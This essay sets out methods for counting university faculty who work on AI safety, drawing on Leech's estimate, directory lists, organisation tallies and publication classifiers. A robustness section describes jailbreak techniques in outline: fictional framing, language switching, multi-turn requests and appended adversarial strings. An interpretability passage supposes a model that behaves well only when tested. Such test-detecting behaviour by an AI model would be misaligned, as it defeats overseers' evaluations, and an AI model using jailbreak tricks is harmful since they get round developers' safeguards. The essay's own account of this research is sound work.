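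None of these figures is a count of faculty. Leech's figures cover academics who work on AI, whether or not they lead a group. He also classed university research by people in EA safety, perhaps a third of that work, as EA rather than academic to avoid counting it twice. His academic total therefore excludes places such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, whose professors would be among the first names on a list of safety faculty.

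The formula also gives an amount of work, like an FTE total, rather than a headcount. If all 90,000 academics spent 1.9% of their research on relevant topics, nobody would pass a 20% cut-off. If full-time specialists did all the work, the headcount would be 1,710. If everyone involved spent exactly 20% of their research on it, 8,550 people would pass. The discount should not be applied to a headcount, since a professor whose research is one-fifth as useful is still one professor. It belongs in an estimate of how much useful effort the field receives.

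### What the commenters objected to

Buck Shlegeris, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the most substantial reply. He thought there was about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right about the relative contributions of the two groups. He mainly objected that alignment probably needs focused attention, so people trying to do something else will probably not help much with its core problems. He also thought the discount was too small, and estimated that EA safety did about 70% of the work when weighted by value.

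Shlegeris didn't convert that estimate into a discount, but a rough conversion is possible. Suppose EA safety consisted of the 110 researchers in the 2019 review, and they produced 70% of the value. Everyone else then produced as much as about 47 of those researchers (110 × 30/70). If everyone else is the illustrative 1,710 people, each produced about 3% as much as an EA safety researcher, which is a discount of about 97%.

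He also pointed out that Leech had listed nine contributions from academia over two decades, then named two from EA safety in recent years that seemed more significant. Leech replied that his list was not systematic, just things he had happened to come across, and that he was encouraged that even he could find nine. He agreed that weighting contributions by value would be better than counting heads, and asked whether anyone had reviewed alignment work this way. He also suggested that the two of them might disagree about how well general AI research skills transfer to alignment. He had assumed they transfer fairly well.

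Leech had credited academia with its supply of senior people. Shlegeris replied, as one of his lesser points, that his impression was that most people doing safety research in universities had advisers without very good ideas about long-term alignment. If so, a count would include some PIs because of papers whose safety content came from their students. A last-author rule can't detect this, but a doctoral applicant could find out by talking to the students.

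A commenter who signed as Vojta asked how much less useful research is when the researcher doesn't know about the danger it might help prevent. He would not have been surprised by a reduction of 10% or of 98%. With the illustrative figures, a 10% reduction leaves 1,539 people and a 98% reduction leaves 34. Vojta saw reason for optimism in the larger reduction, because if motivation matters that much, persuading academics to work on a problem for the right reasons would produce large gains.

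Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, accepted the central point but said that it applied to most of the problems his organisation works on. Leech's estimate should therefore lower the priority of AI safety only if safety gets more help from neighbouring research than other causes do. Another commenter similarly said it would be strange to claim that animal welfare is not neglected because many academics study animals, even though some of their findings are relevant.

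Leech answered that if every cause received the same indirect help, their ranking wouldn't change, but the absolute level would still matter. People planning safety research need to know whether thousands of able academics are about to join them. This is a good answer about planning, but it doesn't fully deal with the animal example, which is also about who counts as a researcher in a field. Nobody compiling a list of animal welfare researchers would start with every zoologist, and Leech's model gives no reason to start a list of safety faculty with every professor of machine learning.

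Two other replies concern the mix of research. One commenter distinguished areas of safety that can substitute for each other from areas that are all necessary. If alignment and robustness are both necessary, a surplus of robustness professors doesn't make up for a shortage of alignment professors, and a single total doesn't show the shortage. Another commenter thought that almost all EA safety research helps safety more than capabilities, whereas most academic AI research is neutral or helps capabilities more. Leech granted that direct work was still necessary.

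He also conceded that the subfields in his argument were not equally relevant and that he did not know how to weight them. Andrew Critch, the co-author of ARCHES, did assign weights, which he called entirely subjective. Critch, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored each area out of ten for how much contributing to it helps to prevent extinction or something comparably bad. He also scored how neglected each area was, with higher scores for more neglect:

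| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar data | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Fairness | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Many researchers would call preference learning, which trains a system on what people prefer, a core part of alignment, but Critch scored it far below fairness. His scores are one person's opinion, but they show that someone who cares only about catastrophe can still disagree completely with the usual order of alignment first and fairness last.

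### Robustness: altered images and jailbreaks

In the standard robustness experiment on images, an attacker changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the classifier gives a different answer. Formally, the attacker looks for a change δ to an image x such that

*f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε*

Here f(x) is the classifier's correct answer for the original image, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest change allowed.

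A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do something its developers trained it to refuse, such as explaining how to make a chemical weapon. The attacker can write a story, switch languages or spread a request over several messages, with no ε limiting how much the input can change. Someone also has to judge whether the answer is harmful, because there is no single correct label to compare it with.

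The best case for counting image researchers is that attacks on image classifiers and attacks on chatbots belong to the same discipline. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe how robustness researchers specify a threat model of the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Red-teaming fits the same scheme, with an ill-intentioned user as the attacker. Researchers also move between the two. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, published a method in 2018 for proving that small changes could not fool an image classifier. In 2023 he co-wrote a well-known automated attack on chatbots, which appends a string of odd characters to a forbidden request. A 2018 count that excluded image researchers would have missed him, though he was soon working on a central problem in frontier model safety.

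The case against counting robustness faculty is that most results on images don't carry over when the researcher moves to language models. A proof that covers every change smaller than ε doesn't protect against an attacker who rewrites the whole prompt. Critch rated research on unfamiliar data 1 out of 10 for helpfulness, and thought it would help more if it covered settings with many AI systems and institutions. He also expected that the area would never be neglected, because companies need robust systems to sell AI products.

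One of Leech's commenters, whom Leech addresses as Dan, described such commercial work. His team was putting AI models into hospital radiology clinics and had to build further models to detect unusual scans and to check that each image showed the right body part in the right orientation. He concluded that robustness was not neglected. This research prevents harm, since a model that misreads scans can injure patients, but it gives a professor no particular experience of supervising a model that acts against its developers' wishes.

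Formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a system meets a specification, has a similar problem. Another commenter pointed out that nobody can write the specification for recognising a kitten, let alone for not manipulating people. He expected verification to become useful for safety only after alignment researchers had worked out what to verify. Someone who proves properties of image classifiers may become a valuable recruit without yet being a safety researcher.

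On balance, Silva's rule for papers also works for people. Under it, jailbreak researchers belong in the middle count, and researchers who study only altered images or noisy data belong in the broad one. Kolter's career is a reason to check the list again every year, but not to include everyone who might make the same move.

### Interpretability: model internals and explanations for users

Research on explaining AI systems has a similar divide. Harding and Kirk-Giannini contrast older work on explainable AI, which might highlight the parts of an input that most affected the output, with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to give a causal account of the computation inside the model. For example, the older methods can show a doctor which areas of an X-ray most affected a model's diagnosis, while a mechanistic account would identify the steps by which the model got from the image to the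 diagnosis.

Studying a model's internals matters for safety because testing its behaviour may not be enough. A model that could detect when it was being tested might behave well only then, so researchers want evidence that doesn't depend on its behaviour. Leech noted that transparency was a core part of 6 of the 11 alignment proposals in a then-recent summary by Evan Hubinger. This gives interpretability the strongest case for being counted of any adjacent subfield, and Critch's score of 8 reflects a similar view.

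Dan, who had surveyed explanation methods, thought that at least 90% of explainability research had very little value for understanding how models work, and therefore no relevance to existential safety. He thought most of it aimed to increase users' trust without measuring whether that trust was justified. He cited Julius Adebayo and colleagues, who had replaced a trained model's weights with random ones and found that some popular methods still highlighted nearly the same parts of an image. Those methods could not have been describing what the model had learned. He also cited Peter Hase and colleagues, who had found that popular explanations did little to help people predict what a model would do.

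These findings count against particular methods, but there is still a case for counting some of the people who study explanations for users. Someone has to supervise AI systems, and research on when people trust a machine too much is relevant to whether supervision works. Critch also values fairness and interpretability research for a political reason, which is that it responds to what he calls governance demand, meaning social pressure for AI to have certain effects. When computer scientists show that a demand is technically feasible, companies find it harder to dismiss as impossible, and regulators can insist on it. This would give research on explanations some value even if nobody ever used it on a dangerous system.

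The argument about governance demand is too broad for a faculty count, however, because it would apply to almost any research that makes AI easier to regulate, including privacy research. Dan also worried that interpretability methods for one type of model might not work on its successors, and that the best interpretability work required an enormous amount of effort. Those are reasons to doubt how much the research will achieve, but they don't affect whether it counts as safety research.

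For the middle count, a sensible rule includes professors who study how models compute their answers and excludes those who study only how to present answers to users. Like Silva's rule for papers, it should not require experiments with the largest models. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Adam Gleave, founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, told the magazine that academic computer science isn't structured to support this. Requiring experiments on frontier models would therefore exclude many professors because of their budgets. The rule should instead require that their research questions also apply to frontier models.

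### Fairness: shared methods and a different target

Fairness researchers start from harms that have already happened, such as hiring software that rejects qualified women. Their work still resembles alignment research, because they too have to turn an intention into something a computer can measure.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 60 in the first group and 30 in the second would repay it. A lender with perfect foresight approves exactly those people, so it makes no errors in either group but approves 60% of one and 30% of the other. To approve 45% of each, it would have to refuse 15 people in the first group who would repay and approve 15 in the second who would default. Equal error rates and equal approval rates are both reasonable meanings of "fair", but here the lender can't have both. Alignment researchers face the same difficulty when they ask what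 "helpful" should mean, and when different users want different things from one system. Critch puts fairness among the areas that involve many people and one AI system, while he puts most of the technical areas in his table among those that involve one person and one system.

The methods overlap too. According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, safety evaluators test language models for both hate speech and instructions for making dangerous chemicals, and developers filter training data to remove both. They also note that some forms of discrimination depend on how an algorithm reaches its decision, so they can't be detected from inputs and outputs alone. Alignment researchers give the same reason for studying models' internals. Leech included some, but not all, of algorithmic fairness on his list of relevant areas.

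Most fairness research has a different target from alignment and safety research. It measures differences between groups, while a model that escaped human control might be equally dangerous to everyone. A lender could remove every disparity from its software without learning whether a more capable system would deceive its operators. The professor who did that work might not want to study that question either. Counting her would mislead a funder who wants to know how many people work on loss of control.

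Fairness faculty therefore belong only in the broad count, unless their papers concern frontier models or the general problem of serving people with conflicting preferences. The counts don't measure the importance of their work, and someone might reasonably think that discrimination in welfare systems deserves more professors than loss of control does.

### The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

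Fairness researchers usually call their field AI ethics, and many object to AI safety researchers' priorities. In March 2023, after an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored harms from systems already in use. Bender is a professor at the University of Washington who has written about bias in language models, so anyone using the broad definition would have to consider counting her as an AI safety researcher, a label she might well reject.

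If a total for "AI safety" includes fairness faculty, readers may conclude that hundreds of professors are worried about human extinction, but leaving these faculty out may mean that governments looking for safety experts never invite them.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety by the aim of reducing harm, and they think safety researchers are already committed to including fairness. They distinguish the concept people believe they are using from the one that governs how they apply a word. Many safety researchers would probably accept the harm definition if asked, but in practice they often treat research on social harms as marginal to safety or outside it. A count based on the harm definition would therefore include more people than one based on how researchers use the term.

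Their second argument is about which concept of safety would be best. They want people to judge each attempt to reduce harm on its merits, without first classifying it as safety or not. They also want researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophic harms to work together more closely, and both groups to have a voice in political discussions of AI safety.

Their definition would not reproduce the broad count exactly. Fairness researchers nearly always aim to reduce harm, but a robustness researcher may only want a higher score on a benchmark of blurry photographs. Applied strictly, the definition would include most fairness professors and could exclude many robustness professors, although people in AI safety have usually considered robustness closer to their field than fairness.

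Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn in *AI Safety for Everyone* that presenting the field mainly as a response to existential risk may exclude people who work on safety from other angles, and may create resistance to safety measures among those who don't believe the predictions. Their later comparison of ethics and safety papers describes four ways to deal with the tension between the two groups, which are confrontation, disengagement, coexistence in separate compartments, and "critical bridging". They recommend critical bridging, in which the groups work on shared problems. A compiler can help by recording each professor's subfield, so that anyone looking for collaborators can find people on both sides.

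Critch also favors a broad meaning of "AI safety", although he worries chiefly about extinction. He thinks the term should keep its everyday meaning, which includes the safety of self-driving cars. He calls the part he cares about most "existential safety" and objects to treating the two terms as synonyms. His terms would settle much of the argument over names. Fairness researchers could be listed under AI safety without seeming to endorse predictions of extinction, and a funder could still get a separate count of existential safety faculty.

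### Disagreements about facts, values and purpose

Evidence could settle some of these disputes. How much research on current systems transfers to more advanced ones is a factual question, and so is the size of the discount. Nobody can observe the future systems, but someone could trace the origins of the safety methods that AI companies use now. If a large share came from professors who had never mentioned catastrophe, Shlegeris's claim about focused attention would look weaker. It is easier to test whether explanations help users predict a model's behaviour, since researchers can run that experiment on people today.

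Other disputes are about values and would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Two people can accept the same estimate of SL and still disagree about whether to prioritize a person who loses a job now because of biased software or a small chance of a later disaster that affects everyone. The argument over who should have a voice in public debate is also partly about values, although whether a count influences invitations is a factual question.

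Todd's objection is mostly about the purpose of counting. He was thinking of someone deciding which cause to fund, who needs to compare indirect help across causes. A doctoral applicant needs neither that comparison nor a discount. Shlegeris and Leech were also estimating the value of research, so neither was proposing a rule for which faculty to list.

An invented country with 225 relevant PIs shows how much the purpose changes the answer. Each PI appears once, under her main subject:

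| Main subject | PIs | Preventing catastrophe | Safety of frontier models | All harm from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing catastrophe or loss of control | 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jailbreaks and red-teaming | 25 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model internals | 20 | No | Yes | Yes |
| General robustness | 60 | No | No | Only if aimed at harm |
| Explanations for users | 40 | No | No | Yes |
| Fairness | 50 | No | No | Yes |
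| **Total** | **225** | **30** | **75** | **165 to 225** |

A funder concerned with catastrophic risk might still want to partly count the other 195 professors. With the illustrative SL of 20% and Leech's discount of 80%, they add 195 × 0.2 × 0.2 ≈ 8, bringing the total to the equivalent of 38 specialists. A student who wants to study jailbreaks doesn't need this calculation and can write to the 25 people who work on them.

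## Counting from self-identification: directories, member lists and named groups

After choosing a definition, anyone counting faculty needs names to check against it. Several organisations publish lists of academics interested in AI safety, mostly to help students find supervisors, and starting from one of these lists avoids a search of every department's website.

Researchers add themselves to some lists by applying for membership or tagging an online profile. This self-identification shows that they accept the label, but it misses professors who dislike the label or have never heard of the list. Outsiders compile the other lists from publications, web pages and personal knowledge. They can include the professors whom self-identification misses, but they can also add people who wouldn't expect to be listed.

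According to the forum post *An appraisal of the Future of Life Institute*, there were a few hard-to-find spreadsheets of academics before that charity opened its member list. The spreadsheets did not make clear which problems each person cared about or whether they wanted to be known for this work. Some compilers avoid this problem by not naming anyone. In *Lots of Links*, a directory of AI safety resources, Linsefors declines to list individual academics publicly and asks readers to get in touch instead. Anyone who merges several lists should record whether each person joined or was added by someone else.

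### The Future of Life Institute's faculty list

The most useful member list for counting faculty is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Community*, which shows professors separately from other researchers. It has 64 faculty members: 28 assistant professors, 8 associate professors, 18 full professors, 3 with research professorships, 3 who give no rank and 4 with other titles.

The list gives a university for nearly everyone but rarely a subject, so sorting by discipline means looking people up. About 57 of the 64 work in computing, engineering, statistics or another quantitative subject, although a few, such as the physicist Max Tegmark, came to AI from elsewhere. The other seven are not professors of a technical subject:

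- Karina Vold and Steve Petersen are philosophers.
- Federico Faroldi is a professor of ethics, law and AI, and Michele Neitz is a visiting professor at a law school.
- Michael Noetel is a psychologist.
- Paul Salmon is a professor of human factors (the study of how people interact with the systems they use), as the University of the Sunshine Coast's *Professor Paul Salmon* confirms.
- Michael Hippke is a lecturer at Sonneberg Observatory in Germany, which is not a university. His Future of Life Institute profile gives his interests as confining an AI system so that it cannot affect the outside world, and forecasting how fast AI might advance.

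Academic field alone doesn't disqualify anyone, since a law professor who works on catastrophic risk belongs even in a narrow count. But 64 is not a count of professors doing technical safety research.

Some of the entries are also out of date. David Krueger is listed as an assistant professor at Cambridge, but *David Scott Krueger*, a staff page at Mila, Quebec's AI institute, lists him as an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal. This moves him from Britain to Canada in national counts but doesn't change the world total. Samuel Albanie is also listed as an assistant professor at Cambridge, but *Samuel Albanie*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, now lists him as a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind, so he is removed from the count.

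Samuel Bowman is harder to classify. The list gives his position as assistant professor at New York University (NYU). In Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman*, he says he works at the AI company Anthropic and is on long-term leave from NYU, where he is officially an associate professor. NYU Center for Data Science's *Sam Bowman* also lists him as on leave. Under the rule suggested earlier, he counts only if he still supervises a doctoral student. Bowman describes his active time at NYU in the past tense and says he led its Alignment Research Group from 2022 to 2024. Without evidence of a current student, he belongs in the separate total of professors on leave.

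Anca Dragan is still an associate professor at Berkeley, as listed, but she also directs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. To decide whether to count her, a compiler would have to ask whether she still supervises doctoral students at Berkeley.

Applying the earlier rules on appointments to all 64 gives this result:

| Rank on the list | Names | Pass on title | Need checking | Come off |
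|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant professor | 28 | 26 | 0 | 2 (Albanie, Bowman) |
| Associate professor | 8 | 7 | 1 (Dragan) | 0 |
| Full professor | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Research professor | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| No rank given | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Other title | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 (Hippke) |
| **Total** | **64** | **51** | **10** | **3** |

The three other titles that need checking belong to a senior researcher at Oxford, a research group leader at Helmholtz AI and TU Munich, and Neitz, whose visiting post counts only if she has a main post elsewhere. The list therefore gives 51 to 61 PIs, or 46 to 55 if only technical subjects count.

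The true range is probably a little lower, because the 51 who pass were counted by their listed titles, and some of them may have moved too. The cases of Krueger, Albanie, Bowman and Dragan can't be used to estimate an error rate for the rest, because these four are well known and companies and other universities are especially likely to recruit them. A compiler should look up all 64. That would take about a day, much less than the next step of reading their papers to see how much of their research qualifies.

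### What members get, and who joins

Joining can bring a professor money. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Membership Community* lists "free students & postdocs" as the first benefit, meaning members can get them funded through the Vitalik Buterin fellowships. Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026* describes the doctoral fellowship, which at American, British and Canadian universities covers tuition, fees and a stipend of up to $40,000 a year for five years, plus $10,000 for research costs. If the research money is also annual, as it was when the scheme began, one student could bring in up to $250,000. Members can also claim up to $3,000 a year for travel.

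Applicants for the postdoctoral fellowship need a mentor, typically a professor, who commits in writing to support their research, according to *Future of Life Institute*, a Harvard University funding notice. The institute tells applicants to use the faculty list to find a mentor. A professor who would like a funded postdoc therefore has a good reason to be on the list, even if safety is not their main research area.

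In return, applicants explain why they care about AI existential safety and give at least one example of a relevant research interest. The Future of Life Institute reviews applications three times a year and publishes the profiles of those it accepts. These requirements filter applicants, but many machine learning researchers could meet them without changing what they work on. In his profile, Albanie gave the examples of how to make large models as helpful as possible to their users and whether models could learn to manipulate people. The first interest is common among people who study language models for any reason.

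Brad Knox, a research associate professor at the University of Texas at Austin, is on the list. He also wrote a testimonial for Arkose, a nonprofit that advised machine learning researchers on moving into AI safety. He recalled realising that his research vision closely resembled the alignment community's, and then having to learn its culture and who funded it. If his research was relevant all along, adopting the alignment label was reasonable, and a count that added him when he joined would correct an earlier omission, though it would look like growth.

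The word "existential" probably lowers the count. A professor who works on jailbreaks may not want to be associated with predictions of human extinction, or may worry about how a tenure committee would view the association. The word also attracts people from outside computer science who already worry about extinction. Noetel wrote in his Future of Life Institute profile that he chairs Effective Altruism Australia and thinks AI is the most likely existential risk this century.

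Membership shows that a professor is willing to appear under the label, but reveals little about what she expects AI to do. In her Future of Life Institute profile, Dragan said she was "highly skeptical" of extrapolating from current progress to general AI anytime soon. She joined because she thinks even narrow AI tools can have side effects that are catastrophic for society. Salmon begins his profile there with decades of research on automation and says that only some of the risks he has in mind are existential.

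It would be useful to know how many professors join for the funding and how many stay away because of the label. Nobody seems to have asked eligible professors why they didn't join. A short survey of them would be cheap and would help more than adjusting the count by guesswork.

### Lists of possible supervisors

Doctoral applicants can also use a table, 80,000 Hours' *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety*. In November 2025 the table stated a total of 59 records, but one of these was a link for sending feedback, which left 58 people. 80,000 Hours grouped them by research area:

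| Area | People |
|---|---|
| Truthful and honest AI | 13 |
| Interpretability | 11 |
| Techniques for enhancing human feedback | 7 |
| Measuring and forecasting risks | 4 |
| Machine learning security | 4 |
| Multi-agent alignment | 2 |
| Other, or several areas | 17 |
| **Total** | **58** |

These areas are close to the middle definition. They include a category for interpretability but not one for fairness. Excluding interpretability would remove 11 people, almost a fifth of the total.

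Of the 11, only Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto is also on the Future of Life Institute's faculty list. The other ten include David Bau at Northeastern and Martin Wattenberg at Harvard, both prominent in research on how models work internally. The ten may object to the word "existential", have enough funding already, or never have thought of joining. A count based only on membership would miss most of the interpretability researchers whom 80,000 Hours recommends to students.

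The table has its own problems as a source of names. "Potential" supervisor is a loose standard, because a student might reasonably write to someone who has published two relevant papers. The 58 include David Blei of Columbia, best known for statistical methods of finding topics in text, and Dan Klein of Berkeley, who has spent most of his career on how computers process language. Either might fail a 50% cut-off. The table also includes Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit rather than a university. It still listed Krueger at Cambridge and Bowman at NYU, although each had left or was on leave.

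Arkose kept a database of researchers interested in AI safety, "especially professors", and noted whether each was looking for doctoral students or postdocs. Visitors could filter it by institution and role. Neither of the other lists gives applicants this vacancy information in the same form. Arkose closed in mid-2025 for lack of funding. It expected the database to stay online with less frequent updates, so the vacancy notes become less reliable each term.

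Someone can also be interested in AI safety without leading research on it. Arkose mainly called experienced machine learning researchers to introduce them to the risks and suggest ways to get involved. It wrote to 200 to 500 people a week, 2.3% of whom responded, and spoke to 311 professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. Some already worked on safety, and others were hearing about the field for the first time. For a count of PIs, the database is best used as a list of people to look up.

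A fourth compilation, the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), organises people by research agenda. The team behind it, who described themselves as non-specialists in nearly all of it, spent about two hours on each entry. The review lists names and, for many agendas, a range for the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs). For example, the Shallow Review website gives 100–200 FTEs for reverse-engineering models and 1–10 for several areas of theory.

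Adding up these ranges would not give the size of the field or the number of professors, because academics and company staff appear together without job titles, and one person can appear under many agendas. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, appears under at least five. A compiler could extract the names, remove duplicates and look up each person's employer, which would probably turn up some professors missing from the other lists.

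### Counting organisations

The best-known estimates of the field's size start from lists of organisations. For his 2022 estimate, McAleese listed the organisations he knew to be working on reducing existential risk from AI, estimated the number of full-time researchers at each and added them up. This gave 277 technical researchers (range 99 to 558) and 86 non-technical ones (range 41 to 203), which he rounded to 300 and 100. The ends of each range are roughly the sum of all the low estimates and the sum of all the high ones, so the ranges are too wide if the errors at different organisations are independent.

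Eight of the 22 rows in his technical table were university groups or institutes, with 68 researchers between them. They ranged in size from 25 researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI to 2 in a group in Prague. Students and postdocs make up most of a typical university group, so there must have been far fewer than 68 PIs.

The technical total counted academics outside those groups only in a row called "Other", which had 80 people. McAleese built the row from the Alignment Forum, which Leech had also used. His first version counted the forum's authors as a group, but a commenter pointed out that four or five of the year's leading authors worked at organisations already in the table. McAleese then looked up everyone who had posted in the previous six months and kept those who didn't work at the other organisations. The row covers independent researchers, people on training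 programmes, students and some other academics. It missed professors who published at machine learning conferences but never posted on the forum.

For non-technical research, he also used self-identification. About 45 people had tagged their Google Scholar profiles with "AI governance", and he found that about eight of them were not at any listed organisation. A tag takes a few seconds to add and nobody reviews it, so it is weaker evidence than a membership application.

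In 2025 he made a new list of 70 technical organisations, of which 68 were still active, with a total of 620 FTE. The 45 non-technical organisations on a separate list had 489 FTE, and he rounded the combined figure to 1,100.

About sixteen of the 70 technical entries are faculty-led groups or university centres. Fourteen of these have a single professor in charge, including Bowman's NYU group, which closed in 2024. The other two are the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Stanford Center for AI Safety. Leaving out Bowman's group gives:

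| Type of entry | Entries | FTE | PIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups led by one professor | 13 | 96 | 13 |
| University centres | 2 | 30 | Several each |
| All active technical organisations | 68 | 620 | Not stated |

University groups and centres account for 126 of the 620 FTE, or about a fifth. The 13 single-professor groups average 7.4 FTE but range from 1 for Roman Yampolskiy at Louisville to 15 for Krueger, so dividing a university's FTE total by an average group size would give a poor estimate of its number of PIs. The list is more useful for finding names that other sources omit, such as Yaodong Yang of Peking University, who is missing from both the Future of Life Institute's faculty list and the 80,000 Hours table.

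A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI who does technical research thought the exercise measured the number of people working at AI safety organisations and significantly underestimated the number working on AI safety. He said many people do such work in places that don't use the label, and he could confirm this for technical research in universities. He added that some of them were more or less completely focused on safety but didn't describe themselves that way or belong to a safety organisation. He expected this undercounting to outweigh the overcounting of staff at safety organisations who do something else.

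He also said that the figure for his own centre was far too low. McAleese had given it 10 FTE, but he estimated about 18 in technical work, after allowing for people on the centre's website who were not working on safety. McAleese's 2022 table had given it 25. Much of the apparent drop of more than half between McAleese's two lists may be estimation error.

McAleese agreed with the first objection and said that he was using staff at safety organisations as a proxy for the size of the field. He said his count would leave out, for example, a researcher who thinks of herself as working on language models and divides her time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. He might add an "other" category for such people. He said he had found organisations with Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, and then visited their websites to make the estimates.

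His reply is candid, but an extra category would not solve the problem unless he could fill it. A search for AI safety organisations finds those that use that name, and the researcher in his example has no organisation to find. The critic suggested checking Chinese research institutes, several of which were missing even though they used the name, and "responsible AI" initiatives at American universities. The Chinese institutes would fit any of the three definitions if their work qualified. Many of the American initiatives would belong only in a broad count.

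The lists can also overcount university centres. The non-technical list gave the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25 FTE, but a member of that centre commented that perhaps a quarter of its work was specifically relevant to governing the most advanced AI, which would be about 6 FTE. Apart Research, a nonprofit, appears twice in the technical list, once with 10 FTE and once with 40. Such errors matter little for judging whether the field has hundreds of people or tens of thousands, but they make small differences between universities meaningless.

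### Hilton's estimate and the academics in it

Unlike McAleese, Hilton tried to include academics outside the listed organisations in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (80,000 Hours, 2023). Hilton estimated that about 400 FTE worked directly on reducing this risk (90% confidence interval: 200 to 1,000), with about three quarters in technical research and the rest in strategy, governance and advocacy. The estimate combined three methods and took about two days.

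The first estimate used AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field. Hilton used the number of staff and researchers at each organisation to judge how many full-time equivalents (FTE) worked directly on existential risk. The database is a poor guide to who is still in post, because 6,172 of the 9,061 positions in one version had no end date. A professor who left years ago can therefore be listed in the same way as one who is still there.

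The second method adapted Leech's. Hilton changed the proportion of academic computer science counted as relevant, to fit a definition limited to direct work, and added an estimate for relevant work in other academic fields. For the third method, Hilton started from McAleese's 2022 figures and made minor changes to how he had classified organisations.

| Method | Technical FTE (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTE (90% interval) |
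|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| Leech, adapted | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| McAleese, adjusted | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |
| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 |

Hilton took the geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product. For technical research this is ∛(196 × 580 × 267) ≈ 312. Adding 107 for governance gives 419, which rounds to the published 400. One very high figure raises a geometric mean less than it raises an ordinary average, which would be 348 for the technical estimates.

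The method that explicitly includes academics across computer science gives the highest technical figure, more than twice McAleese's and almost three times AI Watch's. This suggests that academics outside safety organisations could add hundreds of FTE, even when only direct work counts. But the estimate's interval runs from 125 to 1,848, because nobody knows what proportion of academic computer science to include.

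Averaging makes sense when several methods measure the same thing with different errors. Here the second method covers academics wherever they work, while the other two mostly cover people at known organisations. The mean of 312 therefore covers more than the organisations but less than the whole field, and it is unclear which academics it includes. Hilton was asking whether the problem was neglected, and pointed out that going from 300 to 400 FTE would hardly change the answer. For a faculty count that difference is serious, because the second method estimates the academics it adds as a percentage of a discipline without naming them, and identifying them means going through what they publish.

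## Counting from publication records

Publication records can help identify professors who do safety research without joining a safety organisation or calling it that. A compiler chooses a large collection of papers, picks out those on safety, and identifies who wrote them and who led the work. The compiler then checks which of the leaders hold faculty posts and excludes anyone with too little safety research to qualify. Published studies tend to stop after classifying the papers, so they count papers rather than people.

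### Choosing a collection of papers

The simplest way to build a collection is to search for keywords. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three academic databases for eleven topics, from value alignment to AI privacy, and adjusted the search terms until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant. That figure measures precision, the share of results that belong, but not recall, the share of all relevant papers that the search found. They left out the topic of verification because they couldn't find search terms that gave clean enough results. Many of the papers they found were far from what most people now mean by AI safety. For example, fuzzy systems, an older approach to reasoning with vague categories, appeared as a keyword 929 times.

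Citations can lead to papers that use unexpected vocabulary. In 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) grouped papers by their citation links and looked for groups concerned with robustness, interpretability or reward learning, in which a system learns what its objective should be. The study covered only technical research, so it would have missed law professors.

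The forum post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a more recent such search. Its author started with about 350 papers, collected roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Claude, Anthropic's language model, read the roughly 3,000 it confidently classified as safety papers. The resulting database holds nearly 4,000 papers. The author warned that it was biased towards the starting papers and weak on blog posts. After a commenter's suggestion, he also found that he had nothing from Distill, an online journal that published some of the best-known early work on interpretability.

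Another option is to start from known researchers, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did with 35 labs and some individual authors. That was reasonable for comparing safety with ethics, but it would be circular in a faculty count because it can find only people already identified and their coauthors.

To count faculty, researchers should therefore start with a collection of papers that were not selected for their relevance to safety, and classify every paper in it. ETO has done this for AI research in general, and a tracker published in 2026 does it for three conferences.

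### ETO's classifier

ETO applies its definition of AI safety to the Merged Academic Corpus, which contains more than 280 million articles on all subjects. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant to AI safety or not. Other researchers independently marked 256 of the same articles and agreed with the staff on 75% of them.

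ETO then wrote 83 labelling functions, which are simple rules that vote on whether an article is about safety. A rule might vote yes if the abstract contains "adversarial examples". Most rules used keywords, text patterns or publication dates, while 14 used groups of similar articles. ETO tested them on some of the articles that staff had marked and kept the rules with at least 74% precision.

Combining the rules' votes produced "weak" labels, which are less reliable than human judgements but take almost no effort to apply. ETO could therefore add 15,000 AI articles that nobody had marked by hand. It trained a model on the weak labels and tested it on articles that staff had marked, where the model had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%.

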